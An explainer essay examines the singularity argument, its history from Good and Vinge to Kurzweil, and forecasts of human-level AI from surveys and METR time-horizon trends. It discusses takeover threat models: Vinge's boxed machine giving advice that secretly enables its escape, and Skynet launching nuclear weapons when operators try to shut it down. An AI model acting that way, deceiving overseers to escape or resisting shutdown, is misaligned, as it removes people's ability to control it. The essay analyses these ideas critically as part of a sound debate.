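# Will AI reach human level, race past it and turn into a military threat? The singularity argument and its critics

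## What is the argument, and how did it become linked to the Terminator films?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which machine intelligence passes beyond human prediction or control. People who take the idea seriously mostly expect it to begin when engineers build a machine that is as good as a person at intellectual work. That machine would help to build a better one, which would do the same again, and before long people would no longer be the most capable thinkers. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have argued over versions of this idea since the 1950s. Most of the public knows it from *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, in which a military computer network turns on humanity, but the films and the argument overlap less than people tend to assume.

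### The terms

Human-level machine intelligence means AI that can do essentially every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Many writers call roughly the same thing "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but definitions vary. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) wrote *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* as an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. Its definition requires only that the system be about as capable as a human "across a wide range of domains". That is easier to meet than the first definition, so a forecaster who uses it will give an earlier date.

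Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It is supposed to arise through recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building the next. If this cycle makes AI capability grow very rapidly, the result is an intelligence explosion. There is no fixed threshold for "very rapidly", but a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites, set it at technological progress speeding up more than tenfold in under five years.

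An intelligence explosion is a process and the singularity is a point in history, so an explosion could in principle happen without a singularity if people somehow kept their understanding and control of what the machines were doing. "Singularity" also has an older meaning in mathematics, which includes the point where a curve such as 1/x goes to infinity. The historical claim doesn't require this feature, which is more clearly called a vertical asymptote.

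### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The worry is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Irving John Good, a statistician who broke German codes with Turing during the war, described how this could happen. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that once a machine is good enough at design, people can set it to designing a better machine, and an "explosion" will follow. He thought this could end in utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

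The most widely quoted version came six years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

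This is a neat argument, but it assumes more than it seems to. Good's premise is a machine that already far surpasses everybody, which is a much stronger assumption than a machine at human level. He bridged the gap with a guess about money. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one. That guess is weak support for the premise, and later authors have built more formal versions of the argument. "Unquestionably" is also too strong, because a machine might well be able to design a better machine and still find each further improvement harder than the last.

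Good was an enthusiast at the time, and his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He later changed his mind. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, in the third person, for an award. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

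The word "singularity" came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University; Good never used it for his idea. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives Vinge's column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as the earliest printed use in this sense. Vinge compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which nobody outside can see into, and complained that it made realistic stories about the far future impossible to write. The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity". But as Vinge pointed out, von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress getting faster, whereas the essential point for Vinge was that technology would create something smarter than its makers.

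A decade later he turned the column into an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" along with their users, people so closely joined to computers that the pair counts as superhuman, and biologically improved human brains.

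The essay's main addition to Good's argument was about control. One proposed safeguard was to confine the machine and only read its answers. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. Another safeguard was to build strict rules into the machine's mind. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would build the unrestricted kind. He also thought competition would defeat legal bans, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage and a ban just lets somebody else get there first.

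These arguments from analogy and incentives make loss of control plausible but don't show that it must happen. Vinge himself allowed that the singularity might never come. He wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 could be as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and progress might level off before anything "woke up".

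Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, emphasized long-run trends instead. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he described the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. His main evidence was what he called the law of accelerating returns. On his models, the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years, or 20,460 in total. Half of that total comes from the 2090s, so the figure depends on the doubling continuing without a pause for a hundred years.

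Kurzweil said explicitly that growth would stay finite and would only look vertical to people living through it. He also gave dates for the various stages. His bigger difference from Vinge was that he expected people to merge with their technology until no distinction between human and machine remained, so in his version humanity has no separate party to lose control to. He did warn that the change would amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations.

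### Four claims

So two of the best-known believers in the singularity disagree about whether it means disaster. That is possible because the frightening version of the story is really four claims stacked on top of each other:

1. Machines will reach human-level intelligence.
2. They will then improve fast, through recursive self-improvement, until they are superintelligent.
3. The result will escape human control.
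4. It will use military force against people, either because armed forces put it in charge of weapons or because it seizes them.

The later sections test each claim in turn, because the evidence for one often has little to do with the evidence for another. The fourth claim does not follow from the first two alone. Those two concern what a machine can do, and they leave open what goals it would pursue, what it would have access to, and who could switch it off. A system could be better than any human at mathematics, chip design and AI research without being connected to any weapon.

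Even if the third claim is true, military force is only one way things could go wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse lists hijacked nuclear arsenals alongside engineered viruses and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Part of the fourth claim could also come true with the other three false, because a fairly stupid machine can kill people if an army arms it and lets it choose targets.

### The Skynet plot

In the first two Terminator films, the US military puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its strategic defences to remove human decisions from them. Skynet learns rapidly and becomes self-aware. When its frightened operators try to shut it down, it fires nuclear missiles at Russia to provoke a counterattack that kills most of humanity. It then sends robot soldiers, including the humanoid Terminators, to hunt the survivors.

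The plot assumes a good deal:

- **Self-awareness.** Skynet becomes dangerous at the moment it "wakes up".
- **Hostility.** It regards all humans as a threat, including the side that built it.
- **Command of nuclear weapons.** It can launch without a person's approval.
- **Robot soldiers.** It has machines that can fight a ground war once the missiles have gone.

Of these, only the command of nuclear weapons does not require Skynet to be clever, because in the story people give it the missiles beforehand. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* takes up this part of the film and calls for laws to keep humans in nuclear decision-making. Such laws make sense whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

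The films also became a common point of reference inside the American defence establishment. Reynolds (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes how Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, used the series to think about military competition with China and Russia. The fear in this case is that "they" will have Terminators and "we" will not. This is nearly the reverse of the film, where the danger comes from a machine built by one's own side.

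### General Selva's "decade or so"

The best-known case of an official apparently endorsing the Skynet story dates from 25 August 2016, when General Paul Selva was the guest at CSIS's *Innovation in the Defense Department with General Paul Selva* (2016), a public forum at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Selva was then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-highest officer in the US armed forces. Soon afterwards, in *Pentagon is worrying about 'Terminator' coming true*, Mulrine Grobe (2016) wrote in the *Christian Science Monitor* that a top officer thought a "Skynet-style military network" which becomes self-aware and attacks humanity was not too far-fetched, and quoted him as saying, "We're a decade or so away from that capability."

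The quotation is real, but "that capability" referred to an autonomous weapon. The Washington Free Beacon's *No. 2 U.S. Military Officer* (2016) printed the remarks at greater length on the day of the event. Asked about completely autonomous weapons, Selva said he had in mind "a wholly robotic system" that decides for itself whether to carry out a lethal operation. Technologists had told the Pentagon that this was about ten years away. In the films' terms, he was describing a Terminator, a single machine that kills without human approval, rather than Skynet. Nothing in his description requires self-awareness, hostility to humanity or superhuman intelligence.

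The Skynet comparison came from the reporters. Garamone (2016), writing for the Pentagon's news service, also opened with his own summary of the films' plot. Selva invited the comparison to some extent, since he had been speaking of a "Terminator conundrum" since January of that year and warned at the forum of "something like a Terminator" with no conscience.

The ten years he gave ended in August 2026, though his forecast was not very precise. Garamone reports that he said at the same event that a robotic system able to decide to cause harm already existed: "It's not terribly refined, it's not terribly good, but it is here." The two remarks are consistent only if the ten years referred to a version that works well.

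Selva said the United States would not build such a thing. He described a "fairly bright line": the military would not develop tools that absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence. He was much less confident about everyone else. *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016) reported that he favoured looking at international rules but expected that "there will be violators". C4ISRNET's *AI that can kill* (2017) reported that the following April he described general AI, the science-fiction version, as a "self-aware machine that thinks it knows what's right and what's wrong", and that the military was not interested in it.

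*Artificial Intelligence (AI) And Warfare*, a blog post from the Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, responds to the Skynet version of the argument. It quotes the *Monitor*'s wording and treats it as a case of people projecting human qualities onto machines. Most of its evidence is about how brittle AI was. One image classifier had labelled a husky as a wolf because there was snow in the background, and its developers found this out only when they made the system show which parts of the picture it had used. The post also gives an example of people outwitting technology in Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game. The retired general Paul Van Riper evaded the other side's electronic surveillance by sending orders with motorcycle messengers, and then "destroyed" sixteen warships with a surprise missile salvo. The post concludes that AI systems have no emotions, are not self-aware,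 and will work alongside humans "who will retain command decisions for the foreseeable future".

This is a fair reply to the newspaper story, but it mostly fails as a reply to Selva, since a weapon that picks its own targets doesn't need to be self-aware. The husky example shows that a particular kind of system made bad mistakes at a particular time. That is a reason not to trust such a system with a weapon, but it is little evidence of what later systems can do. Van Riper beat a surveillance network and the officers relying on it, so his victory is a warning about relying too much on technology in general.

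The remaining prediction, that humans will keep command, is about people, so no fact about the inner life of machines can settle it. Selva would vouch only for the United States. He doubted other countries because he thought somebody would break whatever rules exist. Vinge gave a similar reason for thinking a ban on superhuman AI would fail, and a similar concern made Good a pessimist.

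## Can machines reach human level, and how soon?

The usual case that machines can match human intelligence starts from the fact that nature has already produced it once. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) laid out two arguments of this kind premise by premise, so it is easy to see what a sceptic has to deny. He set a modest target, AI as intelligent as an average human within centuries, and assumed that no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate ban would get in the way.

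The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.
3. Such an emulation would be AI.

The last premise is close to true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour. To reject the first, you have to think that something non-physical steers the brain in ways no machine could copy. Chalmers sees little evidence for that, though he is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. The second premise is the weakest. It rests on the principle that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as you like, but that principle sets no limit on the computing power required. A brain emulation could be possible in principle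 and still be useless because it needed more computing power than the planet could supply.

The evolution argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. This depends on the premise that evolution worked by ordinary mechanical means and without an absurd amount of luck. That much luck is hard to rule out, since any creature that asks the question must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, however many planets it failed on. But luck would only make human-level intelligence harder to find, and would give no reason to think that brains do something machines can't.

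So the two arguments give good reason to think that machines can reach human level, but almost no reason to think it will happen soon. They also leave the method open. Chalmers listed brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as candidates, and doubted that direct programming would work. The leading systems of 2026 came from machine learning.

### Two attempts to prove it impossible

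The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programmers were trying to write intelligence down as symbols and explicit rules, but Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't work like that. An experienced driver sees at once what matters on the road, without checking a list of facts for relevance. A rule for what is relevant would need another rule for when it applies, and so on without end.

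Dreyfus's argument was a very good diagnosis of rule-based AI, but it fails as a proof about machines in general, and Chalmers explains why. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols. If it is, engineers can build machines that work that way too. Neural networks are machines of this type. They learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numerical connections, and nobody writes their rules of relevance by hand. Chalmers makes the same reply to those who argue from Gödel's theorem that no algorithm can match a human mind.

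Dreyfus also argued, in the 1992 edition of his book, that a network would generalize the way people do only if it had something like a human body and human needs. He may well be right, but a machine that generalizes differently from people could still do the same work.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a more mathematical case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system well enough to run it on a computer. A complex system, in their sense, depends on its context and history, and keeps changing its own elements and interactions. Past data is therefore not a fair sample of its future behaviour, and equations fitted to that data will go wrong.

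If Landgrebe and Smith are right, their objection damages the second premise of the emulation argument. But an emulation doesn't have to predict what a particular brain will do next. A weather model can't tell you whether it will rain on a given day next year, yet it still produces realistic weather. Landgrebe and Smith would answer with the much stronger claim that even realistic brain behavior can't be simulated, because no stable equations describe the brain. The physical laws that govern the brain's molecules don't change while it thinks, so this claim is about how much computation a bottom-up simulation would need.

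The bigger problem is that machine learning needs no model of the brain, any more than evolution did. The book's reply is that a trained network is just a function fitted to a sample, so it will break down in open-ended settings. Its main example was human conversation, but ChatGPT came out a few months later. It is still debatable whether chatbots "master" language in the book's demanding sense, but the objection has turned from a proof into a prediction about performance, which people can measure.

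### Kurzweil's two dates

The oldest way to predict when machines will reach human level is to extend a trend. Kurzweil did this with the version of his law of accelerating returns in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He noted that the computing power a dollar buys had grown exponentially for a century. He put the brain's capacity at about 10^16 calculations per second and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much by around 2020. Brain scanning would supply the software over the following decade, so he expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029. He predicted the singularity for 2045, when, by his estimate, the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

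Chalmers thought hardware trends were a poor guide, because the bottleneck was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He added that most neuroscientists seemed to find the brain-emulation dates too optimistic. This was a fair criticism of Kurzweil's reasoning, as brain scanning contributed very little to the AI of the 2020s. But it underestimated hardware, because the learning methods that worked improved a great deal with more computing power. Kurzweil's date of 2029 therefore looks much less strange than it did in 2010, though only partly for the reasons he gave.

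Kurzweil's 2045 prediction, by contrast, is about how much computation there will be, and we can infer little from it about what that computation will be able to do.

### METR's time horizon

A better trend would track what AI systems can do. The most influential attempt comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

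METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a large set of tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in simplified form is

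p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human a time t, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. The same curve gives a horizon for 80% success, which is always shorter. If β were 1, it would be a quarter of the 50% figure.

People often misread this number. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

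Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months. As models improved, METR ran short of long enough tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR reported on a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Citing the technology publication The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

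### Extending the line

If a working week is 40 hours and a working year is 2,000, the horizon has to grow 50-fold, or double about 5.6 times, to go from week-long to year-long tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 20 months, so AI would reach year-long tasks in the summer of 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would reach them in early 2030.

The starting point has little effect on the extrapolation. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. So if the extrapolation fails, it will probably be because the trend changes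 or because it measures the wrong thing.

The trend in AI time horizons could change, partly because equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth was therefore easier to achieve. Outside that range, each equal multiple of human time adds about the same difficulty, which supports the more recent part of the trend. Nobody has tested year-long tasks, so we don't know whether the pattern holds for them.

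The tasks are also unusually tidy. Each is self-contained, has clear instructions and can be scored automatically. The human benchmark is someone who knows little about the project, like a new hire. Ordinary work depends on colleagues, past decisions and unstated preferences, and METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference by comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of 33 times would not be a big problem for the forecast, because real work would trail the benchmark by five doublings, or about 18 months. But Naam also reports that the gap is growing, which would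 mean that real work is improving more slowly than the benchmark and the delay gets longer every year. This is the most serious evidence against the simple extrapolation, although Naam's comparison uses horizons inferred from a general capability index, which adds its own error.

It is also unclear what horizon would count as "human level", because a team of people can keep working on a project for decades. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, acknowledges in its forecast *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it's unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough to automate even coding. If no finite horizon is enough, machines can reach human level only if the trend bends upwards from an exponential curve, which never reaches infinity. Forecasters disagree strongly about how much it will bend.

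### What the forecasters expect

The other approach is to ask people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record at predicting world events. Its latest dates are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The earliest forecast dates here are in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues.

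| Forecasters | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2116 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | A commercial AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
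| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

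The answers in the first two rows are inconsistent. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it's 69 years later. The word "occupation" probably makes people picture a whole working life of surgery or teaching, while "task" suggests something small. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions. This is more honest than quoting only the earlier date, as most summaries do, but it doesn't make the underlying answers consistent.

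The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict when most of the panel's own members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this only an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and the 2050 date assumes that it does. Without that assumption, the chance reaches 50% when 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between those points gives an even chance in the late 2050s.

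Some of the disagreement may come from definitions, since under a demanding definition AI reaches human level only when its slowest skill does. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If a necessary skill lags a thousandfold behind coding but improves at the same rate, it will reach coding's present level after ten doublings, which would take three years at the current pace or six at the older one. The delay would last decades only if the lagging skills also improved more slowly, as Naam's data suggest for ordinary office work and as one might expect for physical work.

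Most of the gap between 2050 and 2027 is a disagreement about what will happen, not about definitions. Lifland and colleagues use a higher standard of skill, "better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" rather than the 90th percentile, and still give it roughly even odds before 2028. Some of the gap arises because they leave out the cost limit, assume AI development goes at full speed, and wrote six months later, with newer evidence about how much AI was speeding up work at the AI company Anthropic.

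### The authors of *AI 2027*

Newspapers misreported the record of Lifland's group. The group's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Many readers took this as a confident prediction, but 2027 was only the year the group considered most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later. The most likely year can easily come well before the median when chances are spread over decades with a long tail of later dates.

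The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists median forecasts going back to 2018. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, started at around 2070, then moved to 2030 by late 2020 and to 2027 by the end of 2022. His median was 2028 when the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, and December 2030 by January 2026. Eli Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035 over the same nine months. Several newspapers reported the shift to later dates as the doomsayers backing down.

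The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again, moving Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By November all the authors were forecasting fully automated AI research in 2027.

Few forecasters grade their predictions against events, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did so in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. That is slower than they wrote, but quite good for a scenario that sounded like science fiction to most people when it appeared. The median forecast, however, moved out by nearly three years in twelve months and then came most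 of the way back within the next twelve, which makes it too unstable to base major life decisions on.

### Bad predictions on both sides

AI has a long history of overoptimistic predictions. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two of the field's founders, both expected success within decades. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Minsky said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Good expected his ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for warning about AI, predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, but has since disowned the estimate. Chalmers concluded that such failures should make people revise their beliefs, since many of the predictions weren't obviously unreasonable at the time.

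The sceptics' record is no better. Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the mid-1960s and then lost to one in 1967. Lifland says he and other forecasters "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge in 2022. Early in 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* about her month-old software forecasts. The trend at the time implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and the November figure was about twice that.

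The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also underestimated the speed of progress where its forecasts can be checked. In spring 2026 it expected the best time horizon at 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model scored three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The median expert also gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Reaching that from the May figure takes 1.4 doublings, which would happen by early 2027 even at the old seven-month rate. The panel could still be right about 2050, since general human-level ability is very different from performance on a software benchmark.

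Optimists have tended to predict dates by which machines would match all human abilities, and were wrong by decades, while sceptics in recent years have more often been wrong about particular tasks. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compared five groups of forecasters. All five had recently shortened their estimates, and none looked especially reliable. The review treats the arrival of human-level AI before 2030 as within the range of expert opinion, and the forecasting record doesn't support a much stronger claim.

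### There may be no arrival day

Most of these forecasts treat human-level AI as arriving at a particular moment. But Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, told Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, that machine intelligence is developing so unevenly that "there might never be such a moment".

The unevenness arises because some skills are easier to train than others. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever worked. This is easy when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but much harder when success is vague or takes years to show, as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports this pattern in METR's November results, with models weaker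 at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In the year that AI proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, it still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends from very different starting levels.

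People also change their minds about what counts as human-level intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stone that in the early 1990s many experts thought grandmaster chess would require human-like intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by brute-force search, chess was no longer accepted as a test of it. If this keeps happening, a machine could be far better than people at most things while experts still debate whether it has reached human level. The Forecasting Research Institute in effect accepts this by settling the question with a vote.

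Uneven abilities make the strict definition of human level hard to meet, because a machine with a single persistent weakness fails it. The singularity argument doesn't require a machine to meet this definition. Lifland and colleagues' first milestone covers only AI research, so a system could reach it while remaining very bad at plumbing, diplomacy and most other things people do.

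## Why would machines at human level soon go beyond it?

A machine that matched people at AI research would not surpass them just by existing. Chalmers adds two premises to get from human level to superintelligence:

1. If there is AI at human level, there will soon be AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
2. If there is AI above the human range, there will soon be superintelligence, which he describes as a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

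"Soon" means within decades in both premises. This is a cautious reading, since many people who believe in an intelligence explosion expect it to take years or less.

### Just past human level

Whether AI gets past human level depends on how people build it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but he points out that it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point, making an emulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original brain. Machine learning is a much better candidate, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

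Developers have extended machine learning every year. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade. Meanwhile, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year, mostly through many small improvements.

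Chalmers doubts that this progress would stop at human level, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of possible intelligence. A better reason to expect a limit is that a system trained to imitate human writing may level off near the ability of the people who wrote it. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever works, even if no person has ever tried it. In parts of mathematics, AI has already gone beyond what people had managed. Genewein and colleagues list, among other AI results, a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about quantum computing that human experts had not solved.

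### The proportionality thesis

Getting from there to superintelligence takes a stronger assumption. Suppose the first machine above the human range is 10% more intelligent than its makers, and every machine can design a successor better by the same ratio. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1^n, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. The argument works only if the ratio doesn't shrink. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

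He also describes how it could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the machines would never get more than about 21% above the starting level, so AI would end up slightly above the human range without reaching superintelligence.

Chalmers supports the thesis by arguing that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it isn't evidence about the 49th generation. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent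 than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer. Both objections are right, and they leave the thesis with very little direct support.

Chalmers had called the proportionality thesis perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument. When he replied to 26 commentaries on his article, he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on it.

Both premises also hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a war, a shortage of energy or money, a lack of interest, or a deliberate ban. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely defeater, and it could affect the machines too, if they worked out that creating successors was not in their interest. He was less sure that governments would step in. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy,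 the consensus was that the United States would not prevent such research, because a ban would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Vinge made the same argument about competition.

### Bostrom's fraction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), put the same issue as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one point. Suppose engineers supply 12 units of effort a year and each point takes 4 units, so the system gains 3 points a year. If AI researchers then triple the effort to 36 units, the system gains 9 points a year if each point still takes 4 units. If each point now takes 12 units, it gains only 3 points a year, the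 same as before.

The relation is true by definition, because recalcitrance means the effort needed per unit of improvement, but it helps locate the disagreement. Nearly everybody accepts that AI which does AI research will increase the effort applied, and they disagree about how fast recalcitrance will grow.

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect recalcitrance, his term for how hard a system is to improve, to stay low. For example, people could move the system to better hardware or let it learn from a much larger library. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to matter. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has gained only limited benefits from it.

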